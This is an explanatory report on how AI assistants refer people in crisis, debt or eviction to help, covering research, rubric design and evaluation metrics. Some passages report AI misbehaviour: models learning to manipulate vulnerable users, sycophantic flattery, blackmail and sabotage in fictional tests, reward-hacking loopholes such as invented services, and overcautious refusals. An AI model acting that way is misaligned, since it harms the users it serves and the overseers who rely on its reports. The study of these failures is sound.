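The landlord's notice demanded $3,600 for February and March. The tenant had paid the February rent late, on March 2, but that was two weeks before the date on the notice, and her bank statement proves it. In California, a notice that demands more rent than the tenant owes can be invalid, so the payment may decide the case. The assistant tells her this, shows her the rule and asks her to check the dates of the payment and the notice again.

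The tenant can use the court's standard answer form. The assistant takes her through it one part at a time and drafts the facts for her defence: "On March 2 I paid the $1,800 rent for February. The notice dated March 16 still demands it." The assistant adds no case law. She doesn't know whether the landlord registered the flat with the city, so the assistant leaves that part blank and adds it to a list of questions for an adviser.

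She also needs a form asking the court to waive the filing fee, and another adult has to mail a copy of her answer to the landlord's lawyer.

The assistant then finds the opening hours of the court's self-help centre and the online application for Stay Housed LA, a programme that connects tenants with free legal help. It writes a message she can send tonight or read at the desk: "My eviction answer is due next Tuesday. The notice demands rent I had already paid. Can someone check my answer before I file it on Friday?" If nobody has checked her answer by noon on Friday, she should file it anyway, because filing late could lose her the case by default.

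"So I get to stay?" she asks. The assistant says she has a real defence but could still lose, and that she does owe March's rent. Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Representation in Eviction Proceedings* (2025) explains that even tenants who have to leave can sometimes get a later moving date, a smaller debt or a sealed court record, and that lawyers often negotiate for these. She can ask for them herself. If the landlord's lawyer offers her another deal outside the courtroom, she should ask what happens if she pays a day late, and read that part of the agreement before she signs.

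## Referring people to help they will use

The tenant in Los Angeles now knows when the self-help centre opens and what to say at the desk, but she may still not go. People put off asking for help because they are tired or ashamed, or because they expect to be turned away again. A referral helps them only if they follow it up, and an assistant can make that more likely.

### What 53 people did after turning to an AI

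In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Leah Ajmani and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, asked people what they did next. They collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had used an AI during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 experts (six clinicians and ten advocates). They recruited the 53 in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, and asked each to describe their most memorable experience. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT.

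For 40% of respondents, the crisis began with a painful event in a relationship, such as a family fight, a partner's infidelity or a death. One respondent was having trouble with their boyfriend and wrote, "I don't have any support besides my boyfriend". Another had not come out to their family and lived in a homophobic area. Advising either of them to talk to a loved one could have made things worse.

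| What respondents did after the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a coping skill the AI had suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Contacted a helpline | None |

Ajmani and colleagues count the first three rows, which total 60%, as positive steps. Only 38%, or about 20 people, turned to another person. One of them calmed down enough to call their regular therapist in the morning, and described the AI as a "life-saving bridge".

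No respondent reported contacting a helpline, even when the AI had kept recommending one. One was frustrated that the AI "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling.

These figures probably make AI look more helpful than it is. Readers of a mental health newsletter may be more willing than most people to seek care, and anyone whose conversation ended in disaster was unlikely to fill in a 45-minute survey. Respondents described events from memory, and the researchers did not see the chats. The survey also had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of the 60% would have done the same without an AI, as the person with a regular therapist might well have.

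The helpline result is also weaker than it looks. Only four of the 53 said they were actively suicidal when they turned to the AI, so a crisis line may not have been the obvious choice for many of the others. More than half had never tried a helpline, and just three said they would often or always use one. Even if all 53 had been a random sample and had seen a helpline number, a true calling rate of about 5% could still have produced no callers.

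### Bridging

Ajmani and colleagues interpret these accounts using the stages of change model, a psychological theory in which people move from contemplation, when they recognise a problem, through preparation to action. Someone who opens a chatbot in a crisis already wants some kind of help, but may not be ready to ask a person for it. A helpline number is useful to someone at the action stage. For people at earlier stages, the researchers propose "bridging", in which the assistant uses the conversation to help the person become ready to act. The assistant and the user work out whom to contact, how to reach them and what to say.

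One of the experts had faced a similar problem in public health, with people who were thinking about getting tested for sexually transmitted diseases but hadn't booked a test. She designed an online quiz that taught them about testing as they answered, then directed them to a clinic. An assistant can do something similar by asking, "Who in your life has been kind about this sort of thing before?" To answer, the person has to think of someone they could contact.

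The experts also suggested giving people details of local services and telling them how common their kind of distress is. If someone isn't ready to talk to anybody, the assistant can offer a calming exercise. The researchers treat this as preparation for contact with people, not a substitute for it.

Bridging doesn't replace the referral. Ajmani and colleagues want redirection to remain one option among several, and warn that bridging may be unsuitable when someone needs help immediately. The assistant should therefore give a person in danger the number straight away, and can then help them become ready to use it.

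None of the studies described here compared a bridging chatbot with one that only refers people. The theory behind bridging has a mixed record. In a 2010 Cochrane review, Kate Cahill and colleagues found that stop-smoking programmes built on the theory's stages worked no better than similar programmes without them.

One part of bridging, dealing with whatever puts the person off, has better support. In a 2019 trial on an online peer support platform, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock gave some people in crisis a short automated exercise about their reasons for avoiding crisis services, while others got only the usual list of services. The first group was 23% more likely to report using one. This is a worthwhile gain for a few extra messages, but a small one in absolute terms. If 10 people in 100 would have used a service anyway, the exercise would raise that to only about 12.

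### Helplines, search notices and warm handoffs

People who call a crisis line generally seem to benefit. A 2007 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues of 1,085 suicidal people who called eight US crisis centres found that callers were less suicidal by the end of the call. Those the researchers reached again in the following weeks had also become less hopeless. Ajmani and colleagues cite a newer evaluation by Gould's team as evidence that the 988 line reduces immediate risk. People tend to call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better an hour later without the call. Much better evidence is unlikely, because measuring this effect would mean withholding the service from suicidal callers, which would be unethical.

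Getting people to call a helpline is harder than showing them the number. Search engines have shown helpline numbers above the results of suicide-related searches for more than a decade. Ajmani and colleagues describe such referrals as largely ineffective at getting people to use helplines, citing a 2019 analysis of search data by Qijin Cheng and Elad Yom-Tov. The true uptake may be somewhat higher, since search data can miss someone who reads the number and dials it on another phone, but a chatbot that only displays a number is still using a method with a poor record.

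Health services get better results with a warm handoff, in which the referrer directly connects the person to the next helper. For example, a doctor might walk a teenager down the corridor and introduce them to the counsellor. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2023 study by Anand and Desai, which found that warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. The counsellors worked in the same clinic as the doctors, which made the handoff unusually easy. The finding is also a correlation, and staff may have tried harder to introduce the families who seemed keenest.

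Assistants have little to match this. Participants in the workshop that Saltz and Leibowicz helped to prepare in March 2026 called the warm handoff a core design problem that remains largely unsolved. In August 2025 OpenAI said it would add one-click access to emergency services and was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT. A simpler step would be a button that opens a chat with the helpline and lets users paste in a summary they have approved, so that they don't have to tell a stranger the whole story again.

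### Six steps of a usable referral

The case of the debtor with four credit cards shows how an assistant can prepare a referral without new technology. He has agreed, without much enthusiasm, that free debt advice might help.

The assistant should first pick one service, because a tired user given a list of six has to compare them and may well close the chat. The service has to deal with the user's problem, cover the place where they live and offer a way to get in touch privately, for example without a spouse overhearing. If no service fits completely, the assistant should say what the one it picked can't do.

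Then the assistant checks the service's own website to confirm that the service still exists and is open, and converts the opening hours to the user's time zone. This matters most at night. Ajmani and colleagues cite research that found suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m., when few offices answer the phone. If the assistant can't search the web, it should say so and point to a regularly updated directory. It shouldn't hold back an emergency number while it checks.

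The third step is to describe what will happen. The debt adviser will ask about his income, his rent and each card, so he should have the latest statements beside him. Anthropic's help page has the details nervous callers need about crisis lines. The person who answers may be a counsellor, a volunteer or someone who has been through something similar. They will ask questions, but callers can stay anonymous and decide how much to share. The service is free, and many lines also offer text or online chat.

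Next, the assistant drafts a first sentence he can read aloud to the adviser: "I owe 19,000 on four cards, my wife doesn't know, and I need to work out which to deal with first." The adviser can take over from there. Someone calling a crisis line can begin with less, such as "I'm not sure where to start."

Before he goes, the assistant asks, "Is there anything that might stop you from ringing them tomorrow?" It should ask this even if he sounds willing, because people often agree to a plan to be polite.

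| What the person says | What the assistant can offer |
|---|---|
| "They'll send a letter and my wife will open it." | A question to ask before giving an address: "Can you contact me only by phone?" |
| "I can't talk out loud here." | A service that works by text or chat |
| "Other people need it more than I do." | The fact that helplines also take calls from people who are stressed or lonely |
| "I was on hold for forty minutes last time." | A different channel or a second service, and something useful to do while waiting |
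| "I'll only cry." | A message to send instead, or permission to say just that |

Finally, they agree that if he hasn't got through by phone by eleven, he will use the adviser's online form, and the assistant helps him write the answers now. Without this fallback, one engaged tone could confirm his belief that nobody will help.

The debtor can spend ten minutes on this, but a person in crisis needs a shorter version, with the phone number first and one question at a time.

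### When the person has already tried

Suppose the person awake at 3 a.m. writes, "I rang that line in March. They sent two police officers to my door. I'm never doing that again." If the assistant recommends the line again, the person has good reason to think nobody is listening. The assistant should say that the police visit sounds frightening, ask whether they are in danger now, and then ask what sort of help they could accept tonight.

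The fear is reasonable. Some crisis lines call the police when they think a caller is about to die, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that this can go badly, especially for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence.

The assistant can't promise that a helpline won't send someone without the caller's agreement, but it can describe the risk more exactly. The 988 line has said that fewer than 2% of its calls lead to a connection with emergency services. According to Anthropic's page, helplines generally keep conversations confidential. The main exception is an immediate and serious risk, and even then responders will typically try to work with the caller first. Policies differ, so the person can start by asking, "When would you send someone without my agreement?" Some peer-run lines, including Trans Lifeline in the United States and Canada, don't call the police without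 the caller's consent.

If the person refuses every crisis line, the assistant can help them reach a friend, or a doctor when the practice opens. But if they have already hurt themselves, they need an ambulance even though they are afraid. The assistant can help them tell the operator that they are unarmed and need medical help, and suggest that they ask someone they know to come over.

If a service has refused the person, the assistant should check whether they can fix the reason for the refusal. A tenant who left out a document or called the wrong county's office can correct that and try again. Otherwise, the assistant should look for a different kind of help. If it has nothing left to suggest, it should say so, keep helping with the problem itself, and agree on a day to look again. It should not invent a vague referral, which would only send the person back to offices they have already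 tried.

In the September tests by Nepal and colleagues, some chatbots repeated their referral after almost every refusal, and others dropped it after the first. An assistant can avoid both by no longer suggesting the rejected service but still looking for another person who could help. It should raise the rejected service again only if something has changed, for example if the danger has grown, a new branch has opened or the reason for the refusal no longer applies.

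### On later visits

When the debtor comes back on Wednesday, the assistant should first ask whether he got through to the adviser. If he did, the next risk is that he won't go back. People most commonly attend just one session of therapy, according to research that Ajmani and colleagues cite, and a man who found his first budget meeting humiliating could easily miss the second. If he didn't get through, the assistant should find out why before suggesting anything else.

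All this requires a record of what he has tried, and many assistants won't have one. The assistant can write a note for him to keep and paste into his next conversation, such as "Debt line, Tuesday 10 a.m., no answer after 40 minutes. Online form sent. Phone only, no letters."

A company could store the same information automatically, which would be more convenient but also more dangerous. Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that bridging may require an assistant to ask for more information, and keep it longer, than if it refused immediately. They want companies to store as little crisis data as possible, never train models on it, and let users delete it. If the data leaked, someone could lose a job or a benefit or, in some countries, be prosecuted for attempting suicide.

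Some people return with the same crisis night after night and never contact anyone else. This problem is familiar to services run by people, and some helplines have guidelines on how often a person can call. Ajmani and colleagues suggest that an assistant should encourage these people to turn to others, without limiting their access to the AI. It could say, "We've talked about this six nights running, and your sister still thinks you're all right. Shall we write to her before we go on?" If the person says no, it should keep helping and ask what worries them about telling her.

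### Alerting someone the user trusts

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has had an optional feature that can contact a person on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An adult user names one other adult in the settings, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated systems later detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person. It also encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to begin.
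3. Trained staff review the conversation, usually aiming to do so within an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text or app notification. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, without quoting the chat.

Either the user or their trusted contact can end the arrangement at any time. The feature is available in most countries, but only on personal accounts, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*.

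This is closer to a warm handoff than giving out a phone number is, because another person contacts the user first. Someone who can't bring themselves to write to their sister at 3 a.m. may still answer when she rings. But an hour is a long time in a suicidal crisis, and a sleeping contact won't see the message until morning. The feature can add to a crisis line or an ambulance but can't replace either.

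It also works only for people who set it up beforehand, and many don't know it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never told its journalist about the feature and didn't mention it when a colleague opened a new account. When asked directly, the voice version at first suggested that the feature might belong to another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work with voice, that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts, and that adoption has been good, though it gave no figures.

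Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally ChatGPT would offer everyone the chance to name a contact before an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside had already run focus groups with people who attend peer support groups for suicidal thoughts, and they wanted to be able to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful that the feature would reach people who have never told anyone about such thoughts. They often believe they are a burden, and may not want to name anyone. Fear of being a burden was also the most common reason for confiding in an AI in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, so the feature may miss many of those who most need it.

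The feature also raises privacy concerns. Users who sign up accept that strangers at OpenAI may read what they write in their worst moments. They can remove the contact, but OpenAI doesn't describe any step where they approve a particular alert. A boyfriend who was a good choice months ago could now be the cause of the crisis. Some users may also choose their words more carefully once they know that a phrase could trigger a message, and the assistant would then learn less about the danger they are in. These are good reasons to keep the feature optional and to remind users occasionally whom they have chosen, but not to hide it in the settings.

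Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also get alerts, but these were unreliable in testing. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, also found that ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that its testers thought necessary.

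Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. A human reviewer might also suspect that a new account full of scripted despair is a test. But a teenager can be in danger on the first day of using an account, and a parent who has switched on alerts may assume that no alert means all is well.

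### Alerting the authorities

OpenAI still treats danger to others differently from danger to oneself. Under *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which it published in April, staff notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. For users at risk of self-harm, the policy describes offering crisis resources, encouraging them to contact loved ones and, in the most serious cases, advising them to seek emergency help. In February, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported self-harm cases to the police.

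Companies are under pressure to report more to the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* covers an apology by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to the people of Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town that had suffered a violent attack. Altman regretted that the company had banned an account without telling the police about it. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so that is roughly one referral for every five million. OpenAI gave no earlier figure, and its regular reports are due to start in early 2027.

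Extending this to suicide could save a life when the user won't call anyone. Clinicians may break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, and Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether AI should do the same. But a clinician has usually met the patient and can question them before deciding. Staff at an AI company would judge a stranger from text, possibly without knowing where the person is. Given how many flags are wrong, they would send officers to some people who were writing a novel or grieving. Others would hear about it and stop confiding in the assistant, and they may have nobody else to tell. Companies should not involve the police in these cases unless they can show that the rescues outweigh those harms.

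Even without such a policy, a conversation with an AI isn't secret. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Conversations with chatbots also lack the legal protection that covers medical records in the United States.

A frightened user may ask, "If I tell you, will you call the police?" The assistant has to know its company's current policy and describe it truthfully, even if a flat "no" would get the person talking sooner. ChatGPT could reply, "I can't call anyone myself. OpenAI tells the police about serious threats to other people, and it has said it doesn't report people for thoughts of hurting themselves. I can't promise nobody will ever read this. Are you safe right now?"

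## Training a model to refer when it should

ChatGPT has to learn how to answer a frightened user's question about the police well, because nobody at OpenAI writes its replies in advance. Developers describe the behaviour they want, collect examples and judgements of it, and adjust the model towards replies that score well. Any of these steps can introduce bad habits, even when the aim is sensible.

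### What the companies say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties". According to Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whose summary appears in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, the section is about keeping people connected to the wider world and avoiding patterns that encourage isolation or emotional reliance. The section had root-level authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither developers nor users can override rules at that level. A company that builds a companion app on an OpenAI model therefore shouldn't be able to instruct it to keep users away from their friends.

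A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the Spec around five values, two of which bear directly on last-hope appeals. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. An assistant that refers people automatically ignores their circumstances, and one that becomes someone's only support weakens their ability to act without it.

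*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or privately decides what a user "really" wants. By this standard, the assistant shouldn't tell the debtor that hiding the debt from his wife is fine, or treat his confession to her as already settled. It should point out what he may regret and leave the decision to him. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. This weakness matters here because whether to repeat a referral that someone has refused is a difficult case.

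OpenAI has stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits ChatGPT to encouraging offline relationships and the use of trusted resources, and to urging teenagers to contact emergency services or a crisis line when the risk is imminent.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the constitution a crucial part of training Claude and stresses that the document gives reasons for its guidance. Under the constitution, if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

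These documents set targets for how models should behave. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects to reach within about three months, and admits that its models don't fully match it. One of its explanations is that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. For example, a model might learn to give a crisis number because the word "suicide" appears, rather than because the person could use the number. This could go unnoticed until, for example, a historian asked about suicide in ancient Rome or a user said they had already rung the number.

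### How OpenAI defines a good reply

OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations describes a five-step process. Staff define the kinds of harm that could occur, measure them using tests, real conversations and user research, and ask outside experts to review the definitions. Then they retrain the model or change the product, and measure again.

OpenAI puts the definitions into detailed guides it calls taxonomies. Each one describes a type of conversation and the desired and undesired replies to it. The taxonomy on emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs that someone is becoming exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to the earlier distinction between ordinary and harmful reliance.

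OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with this work by writing ideal replies, analysing and rating the models' replies, or giving general guidance. They didn't always agree on which replies were good (see the next section).

In the post's sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AIs over real people, the model thanks the user, says "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them," and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. The question is useful because the answer might be shame, a bad experience or a lack of friends, and each calls for different help. The rest of the reply suits someone making a last-hope appeal less well, because it assumes that people are giving the user good things, and its offer to be there "anytime" invites the user to keep coming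 back.

The three priority areas in OpenAI's post are psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. They do not include unwarranted referrals, so a developer who copied the process would need to add these as a fourth area, with examples of replies that sent people back to services they had already tried.

### From a score to a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several replies to the same message, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The grader is often another model, because people can't score millions of replies. Anthropic said in December 2025 that it judges what reply is appropriate using human feedback and data generated from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character, with advice from in-house experts.

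The criteria matter a great deal. Suppose someone writes at 3 a.m., "I rang the crisis line in March and they sent the police. I won't do anything tonight but I can't stop crying. My sister's not up till six. There's only you." The model produces three replies:

- **A:** "I'm so sorry you're in pain. Please call the crisis line now. Trained people are there day and night."
- **B:** "I'm so sorry. I'm here, and I'll be here every night you need me. Let's slow your breathing down together, and then tell me everything."
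- **C:** "I'm sorry they sent police when you wanted someone to listen. Do you still feel safe tonight? If you do, let's slow your breathing down, then write your sister a message for when she wakes at six."

A developer's first scoring rubric gives a response one point each for being kind, containing nothing dangerous and naming a helpline. The second rubric replaces the helpline point with three others.

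| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is kind | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains nothing dangerous | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a helpline (first rubric only) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit: suggests help that this person hasn't ruled out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reachability: the help is open now or at a stated time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Substance: helps with the problem itself tonight | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total, first rubric** | **3** | **2** | **2** |
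| **Total, second rubric** | **3** | **3** | **5** |

One common training method compares each reply's score with the group's average. Under the first rubric the average is 2.33, so training makes A more likely and penalizes B and C equally, although C is by far the best reply. Under the second rubric the average is 3.67, and only C scores above it. A, which abandons the person, and B, which invites them to depend on the assistant, now score equally low. The developer could also take a point off B for promising to be there every night.

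Using all six criteria would teach the model to add the crisis number every time, because it can earn the helpline point without taking account of anything the person wrote. C would still win, by five points to A's four, but it would earn a sixth if the model added the number. Almost any other reply would gain a point the same way, including one to a widower who only wanted to talk about his first flat.

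A penalty for unwarranted referrals removes this incentive. Suppose a warranted referral earns one point, an unwarranted one loses *p* points, and leaving the referral out earns nothing. If a referral has probability *q* of being warranted, adding it earns *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) points on average, which is positive when *q* is above *p*/(1 + *p*). A penalty of one point therefore teaches the model to refer when a referral is more likely than not to be warranted. With a penalty of a tenth of a point, the threshold falls to about 9%. A small penalty makes sense for referrals to crisis services when someone may be in danger, because missing one could lead to a death. A larger penalty is better for sending the tenant back to legal aid.

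The second rubric also has loopholes. A model could score full marks for fit and reachability by inventing a free, nearby service that is open at night, so the grader has to check that the service exists. The training also has to include conversations where the best reply contains no referral, or the model will learn to add a well-chosen one to every reply.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

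Developers used to train models mainly to comply with acceptable requests and refuse the rest. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a method called safe completions, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. OpenAI explained in August 2025 that this may mean giving a partial or high-level answer instead of unsafe detail.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. Three replies to the earlier patient who asks about a dose might compare as follows, using invented scores between 0 and 1.

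| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out a new dose | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refuses and suggests seeing a doctor | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Declines to set a dose but helps with the rest, such as finding a pharmacist who is open now | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Because the two scores are multiplied, a reply does well only if it is both safe and useful. This suits last-hope appeals better than a yes-or-no rule, which might have ruled out the third reply entirely. But a safety score for the content of a reply doesn't penalize sending someone away, so only the helpfulness score can. If the grader gives "please see a doctor" 0.8 for helpfulness because it sounds responsible, the refusal gets the highest score.

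### When users do the scoring

The person would probably rate Reply B highest, because it is warm, asks for nothing difficult and promises more of the same. The benefit of Reply C comes at six o'clock, when the sister wakes up. By then the person has closed the app, so their rating would not reflect it.

Ratings also over-represent the people who depend on the assistant most. If 90 people use it for one night each, ten use it for 30 nights each, and everyone rates each night's session, the ten supply 300 of the 390 ratings, or 77%. A user who finds a counsellor and stops coming back therefore has almost no influence on the next version.

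In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. In May OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes models trained on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative or harmful replies. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does, because real users are less predictable than simulated ones. A company that checked only average behaviour would miss the problem, and people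 making last-hope appeals may well be among the vulnerable users.

In the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. A reward based on user ratings could unintentionally undermine that commitment. Developers can still use ratings to check whether a reply was confusing or rude. For conversations about despair, debt or illness, they would do better to rely on trained raters who see the whole conversation, and to ask users a week later whether they reached anyone.

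### Warmth and pushback

Anthropic reports that even careful training involves a trade-off between warmth and resistance to sycophancy. It tested this by having its models continue old conversations from the middle, including some that had become sycophantic. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes changing direction harder.

Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37% of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found in testing that this could feel excessive to users. It reduced the tendency in Opus, which it thinks probably explains Opus's lower score.

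The 10% figure doesn't mean that Opus failed in the other 90% of conversations, because Anthropic did not select the conversations for bad replies and some may have needed no correction. Opus also did very well on a separate sycophancy test where it took part in the conversation from the start. The explanation is plausible, but the three models differ in other ways, and the research described earlier is mixed on whether warmth itself reduces accuracy.

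The result matters most for people who keep coming back. Suppose the debtor has spent three weeks in one long chat in which the assistant agreed that his wife needn't know. When he writes again, the model is in much the same position as in Anthropic's test, and a good score on fresh conversations is weak evidence of how it will reply. Developers can include such long conversations in training and reward replies that admit the change of position: "I've been agreeing with you about this, and I don't think I should have. The longer she doesn't know, the harder it gets."

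### Whether the habit carries over

No company can train a model on every last-hope appeal. A model trained on cases of debt and eviction will also receive appeals from a farmer whose herd is dying and an asylum seeker with a deadline, and it needs to apply the same judgement to those cases.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of carry-over in a very different area. Its tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, did such things in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

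The most efficient training data was a set of chats in which Claude gave thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, which looked nothing like the tests. It brought the rate down to about 1%, using one twenty-eighth as much text as a larger set of test-like examples needed to reach the same rate. Most of the benefit came from the last stage of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each reply to follow its constitution more closely. Without that stage, the rate was 19%.

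Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on examples close to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A company that trained a model on its own referral test could likewise be misled by an excellent score when the model's treatment of the farmer had changed little.

These experiments didn't test referrals, and advising a debtor differs from declining to blackmail an engineer. It is still sensible to write training replies that give reasons ("this office takes cases like yours, and it's open before your hearing") and to check each one against the written rules. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to do this. It found that when models were trained on documents discussing a specification before being fine-tuned on examples, the same examples could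 lead to different values, depending on the specification. A model that sees a thousand referrals might therefore learn that people deserve help they can use, or that difficult people should be sent elsewhere.

Other recent results are also encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and in conversations with many turns. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment in which reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour well beyond the training scenarios. They got the same result with one small open model but much weaker effects with others, perhaps because their data was not good enough or the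 newer models had less room to improve.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In December, seven months after the results of Kutasov and colleagues at the same company, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a good reason not to assume that a model will carry kindness and judgement from one subject to another. Developers can check by leaving some subjects out of training altogether, such as immigration or caring for a parent with dementia, and testing the model on those.

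### What to fix with training, and what to fix elsewhere

Companies also use tools that shape replies after training. OpenAI runs classifiers that block replies that break its safety rules, and it routes some sensitive conversations to safer models.

| Tool | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Habits that should hold in every product, such as asking what someone has tried | Facts that change, such as opening hours, and mistakes that need correcting today |
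| System prompt | Rules for one app, current policies, local services | Behaviour in other companies' products, which have their own prompts |
| Classifier with a banner | A crisis number that appears even if the model forgets it | A poor reply above the banner, or a person who has already tried the number |
| Classifier that blocks replies | Dangerous instructions that the model produces by mistake | The need behind the request, unless something useful replaces the blocked text |
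| Routing to another model | Weaknesses of an older or more agreeable model | Bad habits that the safer model shares |

A later layer can also undo good training, as the refusals on Grok's website suggest. Routing to a second model carries a milder version of this risk. A person who has just confided in one model may take a reply in a noticeably different voice as rejection. The second model should receive the whole conversation and continue from the person's last message, without greeting them as if they were new.

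Anthropic runs its tests on suicide and self-harm without its app's system prompt to see how the model tends to behave. The results are also useful to developers building on Claude, because their apps will not include that prompt. A benefits charity could write its own prompt listing its offices, their hours and the cases they turn down, which training could not keep up to date.

The layers work better when they share information. If the model's input included whether a banner had already appeared, or whether the user had dismissed it, the model wouldn't need to guess whether to repeat the number. It could instead ask what happened the last time the person called.

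## Measuring whether referrals are warranted

A model can fail to give someone a referral they need, or refer them to help they don't need, can't reach or have already tried. Many tests catch only the missing referrals, so a developer who relies on them may choose a model that refers everybody.

### Two models and 200 conversations

Suppose a developer tests two models on 200 conversations. In 80 of them the user needs a referral, like a tenant who has never heard of the court's self-help centre. In the other 120 the user doesn't, like a widower who only wants to talk about his first flat. Model A refers all 200 users. Model B refers 68 of the 80 who need a referral and 12 of the 120 who don't.

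Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of people needing a referral who get one. Precision is the share of the model's referrals that people needed. Specificity is the share of people not needing a referral who don't get one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refers people who need it | 80 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Refers people who don't | 120 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Recall | 100% | 85% |
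| Precision | 40% | 85% |
| Specificity | 0% | 90% |

On a test of only the 80 people who need a referral, Model A scores higher, 100% to 85%. Both models also get perfect precision, because nobody in the test could receive a needless referral. The developer has to add the other 120 conversations to see that Model A also refers people who don't need it.

Model A catches the 12 people Model B misses but makes 108 more needless referrals, so it does less harm overall only if missing one person is more than nine times as bad as referring one needlessly. That may well be true of a suicidal crisis, but hardly of a question about which form to file. Developers should therefore report these measures separately for each subject.

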